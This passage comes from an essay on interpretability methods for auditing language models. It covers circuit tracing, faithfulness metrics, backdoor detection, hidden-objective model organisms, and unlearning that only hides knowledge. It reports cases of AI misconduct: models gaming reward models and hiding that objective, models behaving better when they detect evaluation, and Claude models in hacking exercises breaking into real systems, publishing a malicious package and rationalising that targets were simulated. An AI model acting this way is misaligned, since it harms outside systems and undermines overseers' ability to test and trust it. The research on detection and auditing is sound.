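The researchers tested the method on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice. When they left about 200 neurons unchanged and held all the others at their average values, the model kept almost all of its preference for the right verb. Circuits made of SAE features had to be at least as large to perform equally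 well.

This is good evidence that neurons are a workable unit for tracing. But subject-verb agreement depends only on whether the subject is singular or plural, and the test sentences followed fixed patterns. The circuit was also too large for anyone to read connection by connection. Starting from 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed roughly 100,000 connections to preserve a little over 80% of the model's preference.

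They also repeated the Dallas case in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method found 257 important neurons, and they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same kinds of groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling each group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer in a sensible way for five of the six groups. They chose the strength for each group from a wide range, up to four times the normal activation in either direction, so these tests are better evidence of what the neurons can do than of how much they normally contribute.

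By changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23, the researchers could make the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions. This neuron has a readable description, a place in a circuit and a clear effect, which is close to what an auditor would like to find. But it helps determine what kind of answer the model gives and doesn't recognise that Dallas is in Texas. A similar search on malware might find a neuron that makes the model say "malicious" after other neurons have detected the malware.

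### Training models to have small circuits

Another approach is to train a model so that its circuits are small. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

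For each of 20 simple coding tasks, the researchers then removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance on that task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted text equally well.

One circuit determines whether a language model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another activates positively for a double mark and negatively for a single mark. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where its sign determines the closing mark.

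Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the signal gets weaker as the text gets longer. The researchers correctly predicted that a long enough nested list would make the model close one bracket where it should close two. Such lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is perhaps the paper's most encouraging result for an auditor, because the researchers used their understanding of the circuit to predict a mistake they hadn't yet seen.

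Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Making a model sparser without changing its total number of weights also makes it worse at predicting text. Even in these small models, the circuits for harder tasks still spread some concepts over several nodes.

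A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, but that this isn't true of dense models. An auditor usually has to examine an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues experimented with "bridges", which translate between the activations of a dense model and a sparse one trained alongside it. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to carry the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They suggest training bridged models on narrow but important subjects, such as deception. Judging software packages could be another such subject, but it is a much harder task than choosing the right quotation mark.

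### From code to verdict

Suppose a language model is shown a package whose install script steals credentials and is then asked, "Is this package malicious or harmless?" A circuit that explained the model's answer would have to cover four stages, and at each stage a simpler mechanism could produce a similar graph.

| Stage | What the circuit should show | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
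| Recognising the parts | Units respond to the credentials file, the reading of it and the upload | Units respond to a variable name or a comment |
| Linking them | Attention connects the uploaded data to the file it came from | Two units fire separately and both raise the score |
| Judging the purpose | Evidence such as running unasked at installation separates theft from backup | The same units drive the verdict on a backup script |
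| Giving the answer | The result reaches the final token and favours "malicious" over "harmless" | A unit favours whichever answer comes first in the question |

A neuron that detects malicious code would probably belong to the third stage. It should receive input from units that detect the parts of the attack, and its output should affect the verdict. If it has the right inputs but almost no influence on the answer, the model isn't using it to judge the package. If it has a strong influence but its inputs come mainly from the wording of the question, it is more likely to be a neuron that promotes a particular answer.

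The third stage is the hardest to establish. The investigator should also trace the matched backup script and compare the two graphs. A swap like the one between Texas and California would then be a strong test. If the investigator replaces only the activations that represent evidence about purpose with the corresponding ones from the backup script, the verdict should change to "harmless", while the units for reading and uploading files should stay active.

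An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so the investigator should trace several malicious packages, covering different kinds of theft and coding styles, and check that the candidate occupies the same place in each graph. The investigator should also report how much of the verdict comes from error nodes. If most of the candidate's input comes from them, the circuit leaves the detection mostly unexplained.

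Many current models also generate written reasoning before the answer. An attribution graph for the final word might then lead back only to a sentence in that reasoning that already labels the script a credential stealer. To reach the code, the investigator would have to trace back from the token where the reasoning first settles on that judgement.

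## Checking whether a circuit explanation is right

A circuit can leave out much of what the model does even when its parts have sensible labels and fit together in a sensible order. The basic check is to run the model with only the circuit active and see how much of the behaviour remains.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The researchers who traced the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small proposed three criteria, which others have since refined. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour the circuit produces by itself. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it as

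faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Each term is a score, such as the logit for "malicious" minus the logit for "harmless", averaged over the prompts. "Circuit" is the score after the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, and "empty" is the score after ablating everything. If the full model scores 4, the empty model 0 and the circuit 3.4, faithfulness is 3.4 / 4, or 85%.

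For completeness, the researcher does the reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. Arora and colleagues use the formula

completeness = (model without the circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

so the best result is 0, meaning that none of the behaviour remains. (Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the same word for how much of the behaviour a circuit explains, so there a high score is good.) A minimal circuit has no spare parts. This matters because the whole model is perfectly faithful and complete, but it explains nothing.

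A circuit can do well on faithfulness and badly on completeness. Suppose a model recognises credential theft by two routes, the path of the credentials file and the upload, and either route alone produces most of the score for a "malicious" verdict. A circuit containing only the file route scores 3.4, so its faithfulness is 85%. But when the researcher removes that circuit from the full model, the upload route still produces a score of 3.2, so completeness is 80% instead of 0. The circuit is one real route to the verdict, but an auditor who mistook it for the whole mechanism would wrongly expect the model to stop recognising theft once the circuit was removed.

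*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns similar criteria into strict statistical tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test adds random paths to the circuit and checks whether removing each original edge matters more than removing an added one.

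| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled into small models by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Next variable name in a Python docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (years) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it means only that the test found no difference. That result is more likely with a small dataset, and the researchers didn't measure how often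 their tests miss a real difference.

In a 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

### The score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the indirect-object circuit. The original researchers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name when they replaced the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with their averages. However, they had described the circuit as a set of edges. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside it instead, the median score rose to well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. The score fell when they used activations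 from another prompt instead of averages, and also when they ignored the token positions that the circuit specifies.

Testing a circuit's exact edges matters because a common shortcut keeps every outgoing connection from any component where one of those edges starts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that this shortcut made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than keeping only the chosen edges did.

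For other choices there may be no right answer, because the ablation partly defines what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny hand-compiled model that outputs the proportion of x's so far in a sequence. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection. Swapping in the value from another prompt changes nothing, so the circuit can leave it out. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the true circuit and concluded that three search algorithms, all of which relied on swapping, had failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by swapping too, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

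The cutoff for calling a circuit faithful can also change a conclusion. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares indirect-object circuits in an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one. The two models need equally large circuits to reach 85% faithfulness, but the ordinary model needs a much larger circuit than the adversarially trained one to get close to 100%.

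### Averages that hide failures

Suppose the full model scores 4 on every prompt, while the circuit scores 6 on half of them and 0.8 on the rest. The circuit's average is 3.4, so its faithfulness is again 85%, even though it doesn't match the model on any prompt. Miller and colleagues found a similarly wide spread in the indirect-object circuit, whose faithfulness on a few prompts was tens of thousands of per cent.

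*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that very large ratios are an artefact of the metric, not a sign of a serious defect in the circuit, when the full model's score is close to zero. If the model scores 0.01 on a prompt and the circuit scores 1, the ratio is 10,000%, mainly because the model had almost no preference. This is a good reason to divide the average scores instead of averaging the ratios, but it doesn't help with the 6 and 0.8 in the example above. Researchers should therefore also report the difference between the circuit's score and the model's on each prompt.

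The circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes too. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compares the circuit's answer with the model's choice, not with the correct label. If a model misses 20 of 100 malicious packages and a circuit catches all 100, the circuit matches every label but disagrees with the model on 20 packages.

### Testing on other prompts

Researchers often find and test a circuit on sentences built from the same few templates. Even within the original indirect-object sentences, Miller and colleagues found that the circuit was more faithful when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John…") than when it came second. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites later work in which the same circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs and different templates produced different circuits in three models.

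*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits more thoroughly, by finding one for each variant of a task and scoring it on the other variants' test data. A task with 17 variants has 289 combinations of circuit and test data, and the researchers measured 151 of them. A negative score means the circuit does worse than a model with everything ablated.

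If a circuit found for one task also has high faithfulness on a second, it may not be specific to the first. In *GKnow* (2026), a circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes had higher faithfulness on a pronoun task than the circuit the researchers had found for that task.

### Several circuits that fit equally well

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass the usual tests. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. When they interpreted the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

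The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because adding a harmless spare connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. Training a network on several tasks at once also reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, and language models learn many more. Still, Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why it would.

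*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that searches for a circuit can also give different results in language models, but that the differences may matter less than they seem. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of words, and the researchers varied how common the words were. Circuits for rare words were larger and had different edges, which could easily be mistaken for a separate mechanism. But edges specific to one group of words also worked on the others, and even repeated searches on equally common words gave different edges. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

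The researchers also trained small models to use two separate rules, and in six of these the same tests did detect the difference. This makes the main result more convincing, but that result covers only connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Two circuits could share those connections and still use different neurons.

### What error terms conceal

Another weakness of circuits made of learned features is that researchers may include the error terms as if they were ordinary parts. Arora and colleagues allowed this when they tested SAE circuits, following standard practice. If ablating the error terms lowered such a circuit's faithfulness from 85% to 30%, most of its success would depend on something nobody has explained. A large drop is plausible because a transcoder without error terms often changes the model's top prediction.

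Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the unexplained variance as well:

unexplained variance = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than using the average every time. The researcher should calculate this on the prompts in question, not on ordinary text.

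### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers used to test each new circuit-finding method on tasks and metrics they chose themselves, so it was hard to tell which methods were better. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, provides shared tasks, fixed counterfactual prompts and a private test set. The tasks are indirect-object sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

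One of its main measures is the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, over circuits of many sizes. Zero is perfect. These results come from the private test set, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
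| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Gradient scores | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients (on inputs) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Gradient methods do very well on the formulaic tasks but clearly worse on the science questions, which are closer to judging code. The shared task brought modest gains. One team improved some scores by combining several methods, but reported results only for the two smallest models. Another team discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its method was among the best on several tasks, but it did worse than plain gradient scores on multiple-choice questions in Llama (0.45 compared with 0.09, where lower is better). In 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that RelP, the method they used to trace neurons, was the best attribution method on the benchmark.

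We can learn little about very small circuits from these averages, because half of the measure comes from circuits with at least 50% of the model's edges. A method whose circuits explained nothing with 5% of the edges and everything with 10% or more would still score about 0.075. Judging by the figures in *GKnow*, 5% of the edges in a model with 8 billion parameters is more than 70,000, which is too many for anyone to read.

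### Predictions count for more than scores

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their own result, that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Sharkey and colleagues likewise define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals.

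This reply works well for someone who wants to know how a model will behave, but less well for a claim about one neuron. If some equally faithful circuits include the neuron and others don't, finding it in one of them doesn't show that the model needs it.

The most persuasive evidence comes from interventions whose result the explanation predicts. Mueller and colleagues give an example from arithmetic, which works like the swap between Texas and California. A model adding 17 and 25 may represent the carried 1 somewhere in its activations. If a researcher has found the right place, replacing that value with the one from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Using tests like this, they found strong evidence that models answering multiple-choice questions first work out the position of the right answer and then look up its letter.

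More than one explanation can pass even this test. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways of matching two rival algorithms to the neurons, all with perfect scores on such swaps. Testing the explanations' predictions about new kinds of input would help rule some out. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much an explanation improves people's predictions of a model's behaviour on unseen prompts.

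### Applying the tests to code

When testing a circuit that judges code, it is hard to decide what should replace the ablated parts of the model. In an indirect-object sentence, a researcher can change one name and leave every other token in place. A credential stealer and its matched backup script may differ in dozens of places and have different lengths, so token 200 in one may not correspond to token 200 in the other. Replacing activations with their average at each position fails for the same reason.

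Where possible, the researcher should change a single detail and keep the number of tokens the same, for example by replacing an unknown server's address with the company's own. The resulting circuit explains only how the model responds to that detail, so the researcher needs several edits. Where no small edit works, the researcher can use unpaired sentences, as Arora and colleagues did in one experiment. They scored each neuron against a baseline of zero instead of its activation on a partner sentence, then tested the circuit by holding everything outside the circuit at its average value. Their main findings held, but the sentences they tested were short and formulaic.

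Malicious and harmless scripts need separate scores. Suppose the fully ablated model scores 3 on every script, which leans towards "malicious". An empty circuit would then give the right verdict on every credential stealer, so it would get a perfect score on them if we counted correct verdicts. If the full model scores 4 on those scripts, the formula correctly gives the empty circuit a faithfulness of 0.

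The researcher should also find circuits for several kinds of malware, including disguised code, and score each circuit on all the other kinds. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, adds a comparison with random circuits of the same size, because a high score may otherwise be an artefact. Repeating the search shows how often the candidate neuron turns up, but it can take a lot of computing time. Finding the 75 Pythia circuits took roughly 736 GPU-hours, on prompts of only 21 tokens. For 400-token scripts, a gradient method is probably the only practical way to repeat the search many times.

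Finally, the researcher should write down predictions before running the model. If the circuit depends on the code running at installation, moving that code into a function that the user has to call should lower the "malicious" score, and renaming the variables shouldn't. Someone who has read the scripts but hasn't seen the circuit should make predictions too, because common sense alone might be enough to get many right.

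## Auditing a model for hidden or planted behaviour

An auditor who checks a model for hidden behaviour usually doesn't know which concept to look for, unlike someone who tests a malicious-code neuron or circuit. The model might put flaws into payment software, recommend one company's products or leak passwords, and it might do so only when a particular phrase or date appears in its input. Researchers call behaviour that depends on such a trigger a backdoor. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), models with backdoors behave normally under almost all conditions, so a practical scan can't assume anything about the trigger or the behaviour.

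The auditor also has no labelled examples of the behaviour, so can't calculate recall. Researchers can only learn how often a method misses hidden behaviour by testing it on models in which someone has planted some.

### From a list of neurons to a confirmed behaviour

Many models are finetuned versions of public ones, meaning that someone has trained an existing model further on new data. If the original is available, the auditor can compare the two models neuron by neuron. For a given text, let a and w be a neuron's activation and output vector in the base model, and let a′ and w′ be the same quantities in the finetuned model. The change in what the neuron adds to the residual stream is

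a′w′ − aw = (a′ − a)w + a′(w′ − w)

The term (a′ − a)w is large if the neuron now fires differently, and a′(w′ − w) is large if it now writes something different. Suppose a neuron's output vector promotes words about downloading files and hasn't changed, but the neuron's activation on a text containing a certain date has risen from 0.1 to 6. The auditor has a possible trigger (the date) and a possible behaviour (an unwanted download).

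This comparison finds a backdoor only if the auditor's texts happen to include the trigger. Comparing weights requires no text, so the auditor should also rank neurons by how much their weight vectors have changed. Microsoft advises comparing every version of a model with its declared base before deployment and after each update (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Legitimate finetuning changes weights broadly, so a large change confined to a few vectors is worth investigating.

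However, a difference from the base model isn't evidence of sabotage. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. These models all differ from their originals, so a backdoor added at the same time would be only one of the changes.

Without a base version to compare against, the auditor can list only units that look unusual, such as neurons that rarely fire but make shell commands more likely when they do. Finding planted units this way is much harder, because a large model has many strange neurons that nobody planted.

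Either list only gives the auditor hypotheses to test against the model's behaviour. In the example above, the auditor could give the model 50 coding tasks that mention the date and the same 50 tasks with a different date. If the model adds an unexplained download to 40 of the first set and none of the second, the behaviour is real, whether or not the neuron contributes to it. To test the neuron's role, the auditor can restore its original weights and repeat the tasks. This is a fairer test than setting the neuron to zero, because the base model worked normally with those weights. Running the tasks on the base model would also show whether the finetuning introduced the behaviour.

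Harabor and colleagues tried to disable backdoors without first finding them. They steered 16 backdoored models, with up to 8 billion parameters, along a direction built from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models. This worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

### Experiments with a known answer

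In the best-known test of auditing, at Anthropic in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, even by exploiting their flaws. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing supposed flaws, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and not to admit its objective. The model also exploited flaws that appeared only in the documents.

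The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all uncovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, failed. The successful teams' methods included examining SAE features, writing prompts designed to expose the objective, and searching the training data.

This was an encouraging result for internal tools, but the experiment can't show how much they contributed. The three teams that could look inside the model could also read the documents that had taught it about the flaws, and an SAE feature is much easier to interpret when you can look up the training examples that activate it. No team had the weights without the training data, which is often the situation of someone auditing a downloaded model. Only one team couldn't look inside the model, so its failure could also have been partly due to the team itself.

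*AuditBench* (2026) replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the investigation with different tools. The benchmark consists of 56 models that have hidden behaviours, some subtle and others obvious, and have been trained not to confess them. The agent investigates each model autonomously, using whichever tools the researchers provide.

Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send prompts and read responses. The most effective of these used other language models to generate a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that did well when tested separately didn't improve the agent's performance, which the researchers call a "tool-to-agent gap". A tool might list 100 words associated with a model's activations, including three that point to the hidden behaviour. In a separate test, a judge who knows the behaviour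 can credit the tool for those three words, but the agent has to notice them among the other 97 and think of a prompt to follow them up.

A more favourable result comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the language model under study, which the researchers train further. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction:

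activation h → description → reconstructed activation ĥ

An NLA's description is a paragraph that anyone can read, unlike an SAE's list of features. On an automated benchmark, agents with NLAs did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which all the winning teams in the 2025 game had.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, since NLAs are a newer tool and the benchmark that favoured them involved a single misaligned model. But Anthropic warns that NLAs can confabulate, a risk that a list of neurons doesn't carry. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true ones, although the descriptions did become more informative during training. An agent could waste a lot of time on an invented clue, or report it as a finding.

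### What finetuning changes in the neurons

Shone and Dunlap audited finetuned models by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the base model. They applied the method to models with backdoors and to two other effects of finetuning, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from training data that appears unrelated to it. For example, training on number sequences can give a model a preference for cats.

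The comparison helped them find neurons behind the trained behaviours, and they built auditing methods that use the weights to look for such behaviours. They also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons learned in the original training, so descriptions of the base model's neurons may still apply afterwards. A neuron that promoted shell commands before finetuning probably still does so, and the auditor can concentrate on when it fires.

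Subliminal learning is perhaps the best argument for looking inside a model. If a model picks up a trait related to cats from training on a list of numbers, reading the list won't reveal the trait, and an auditor has little reason to ask the model about cats. A change in neurons that promote words about cats would at least give the auditor a reason to ask.

Shone and Dunlap also examined unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They tested public models that developers had trained to forget hacking knowledge. Some of the models scored close to 25% on the usual test, WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Guessing among the four options would give about the same score. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers.

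According to a Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 14 of 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. A model that knew nothing about hacking might also do better than 25% on this test, because some wrong answers are implausible, so the ranking alone is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the models kept the knowledge.

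The experiments on the models' internals are stronger evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning. In several models, the researchers returned a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed correct answers ranked first again. So small a change would be unlikely to do this if training had erased the knowledge.

The unlearning methods seemed to hide the answers in two main ways:

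- Some worked like a backdoor, with text about cybersecurity as the trigger. When the model read such text, its internal computation went wrong. In models trained with two of these methods, K-FADE and CUT, unlearning shifted the activations in a single direction whenever the model read a cybersecurity question. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.
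- Others (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) blocked the answer near the output. The answer seemed to emerge partway through the model, and later layers then suppressed it. Neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times more active, and with TAR the increase could be several hundredfold.

The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test were backdoor-like, so an auditor who relied on that test would have given the highest ratings to models that may still contain the knowledge. 凤凰网 also describes a 2024 experiment in which Deeb and Roger finetuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that couldn't be deduced from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

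Hiding knowledge may still stop a casual user from getting a dangerous answer. It gives much less protection when the weights are public, because anyone can finetune the model or edit its neurons.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Nearly all these experiments use model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have a known behaviour. They usually do this by finetuning a finished model on examples of the behaviour or documents about it. A behaviour that emerged during ordinary training might leave much fainter traces.

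In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training method affects how easy a behaviour is to find. Starting from two open models with about a billion parameters each, they trained 61 models, each with one of three harmless quirks. Some treated false claims about baking cakes as true, some favoured Italian food, and some brought up submarines in any military context.

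They used seven training methods. Six added the quirk to a finished model by training it on example answers, invented documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh put the quirk into the data for one of the original model's own training stages, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise. They also made 96 more models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

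A strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates when prompted. On the final test, nearly all the models had rates within six percentage points of the model with the built-in quirk. The researchers then tried several tools, including the J-lens and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

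How often a quirk was identified depended heavily on the training method. With activation oracles, an investigator that didn't know the quirk identified it 41.1% of the time in the 61 trained models and 16.3% of the time in models distilled from them. The rate was 5.6% for models whose teachers had learned from pairs of answers. The models with built-in quirks were usually among the hardest to interpret. SAEs gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

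Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary finetuning data may be stylistically unnatural and so leave a signature that the tools detect. A distilled model learns the quirk from its teacher's normal-sounding answers, so it may not have this signature. Mixing in unrelated data, which researchers had thought would make quirks harder to find, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

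These models were small, and a taste for Italian food is very different from a plan to sabotage code. The study also didn't test the neuron-by-neuron comparison that Shone and Dunlap used, so we don't know how much worse that method would perform. Still, the researchers controlled for the strength of the quirk, the most obvious alternative explanation, and *AuditBench* likewise found that success depended greatly on how its models were trained. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that the choice of training method affects how natural such models are in other ways, even when they show the planted behaviour equally often. In one set of models, standard finetuning reduced a score for how natural their written reasoning was to 46.7% of the base model's. These measures of naturalness also correlated with how well interpretability tools recovered the behaviour.

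I would therefore treat success rates on standard model organisms as optimistic for an audit of a real model. The tools in *The Model Organism Lottery* also generally did best when they could compare a model with its original version, but a company that trains a new model from scratch may have no obvious version to compare it with.

In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues reported in *Lazare, veni foras* that fewer than ten neurons can hold a planted behaviour, or backdoor. Their scanner flagged 91.4% of altered checkpoints (saved copies of a model), with a false-positive rate of 9.7%. At those rates, if one checkpoint in 100 had a backdoor, fewer than one in ten of the flagged checkpoints would contain one. The scanner worked without the original weights, but Pogorelec quotes one of the researchers as saying that reliable detection requires them and that no scan can prove a model safe.

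### Audits of released models

When developers audit their own models before release, nobody knows in advance what they should find. Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why good behaviour in tests isn't enough, and how internal evidence can help interpret test scores. As Neel Nanda recounts in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model appeared 0% misaligned on Anthropic's tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed internal representations associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases.

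Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it suspected a test, so readers could have noticed this in its transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe less visible cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where NLAs indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. NLAs can invent things, so the researchers checked their case studies with independent methods, such as other interpretability tools and changes to the prompts.

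Anthropic's investigation of four security incidents in 2026 is a harder test of what internal evidence can add. Claude models taking part in hacking exercises had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they broke into real systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI that 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials that one of those systems leaked to enter a security company's database.

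Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic at first largely accepted this as an explanation. It later concluded that the model had been biased towards dismissing evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic also concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

Most of the evidence for the new conclusion came from the model's behaviour. The investigators showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of its actions. The investigators also reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. It said the target might be real in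 about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

Results from the internal tools also hinted that the model had doubts it didn't express. Of 234 actions in which it described its environment as simulated, 44 (19%) had an NLA description indicating that the environment was real. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. It found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

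Both results agree with the behavioural experiments, but neither is strong evidence. The difference in the template lens is small, and the 19% would be more informative if compared with the rate at which NLAs give the same signal when an environment really is simulated. NLAs also described 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions (4%) as rationalisations. Anthropic notes that "building a justification" may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated.

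For another incident, the investigators had a better comparison. An internal research model often wrote that it wouldn't attack real targets and then carried on, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated. NLAs gave a stable signal of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers, and no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But a signal that appears in only about 5% of answers could easily be absent from a small comparison group. In a group of 15, for example, it would be absent about half the time even if the true rate were the same.

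Anthropic calls the internal evidence weakly suggestive and says it trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This seems fair. Anthropic also found the incidents by searching transcripts, not by using the internal tools. Its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

A reliable malicious-code neuron probably wouldn't have helped much here. The exercise required hacking, so the neuron should have fired on the package whether its targets were real or simulated. The investigators needed to know whether the model recognised that it was attacking real people's systems.

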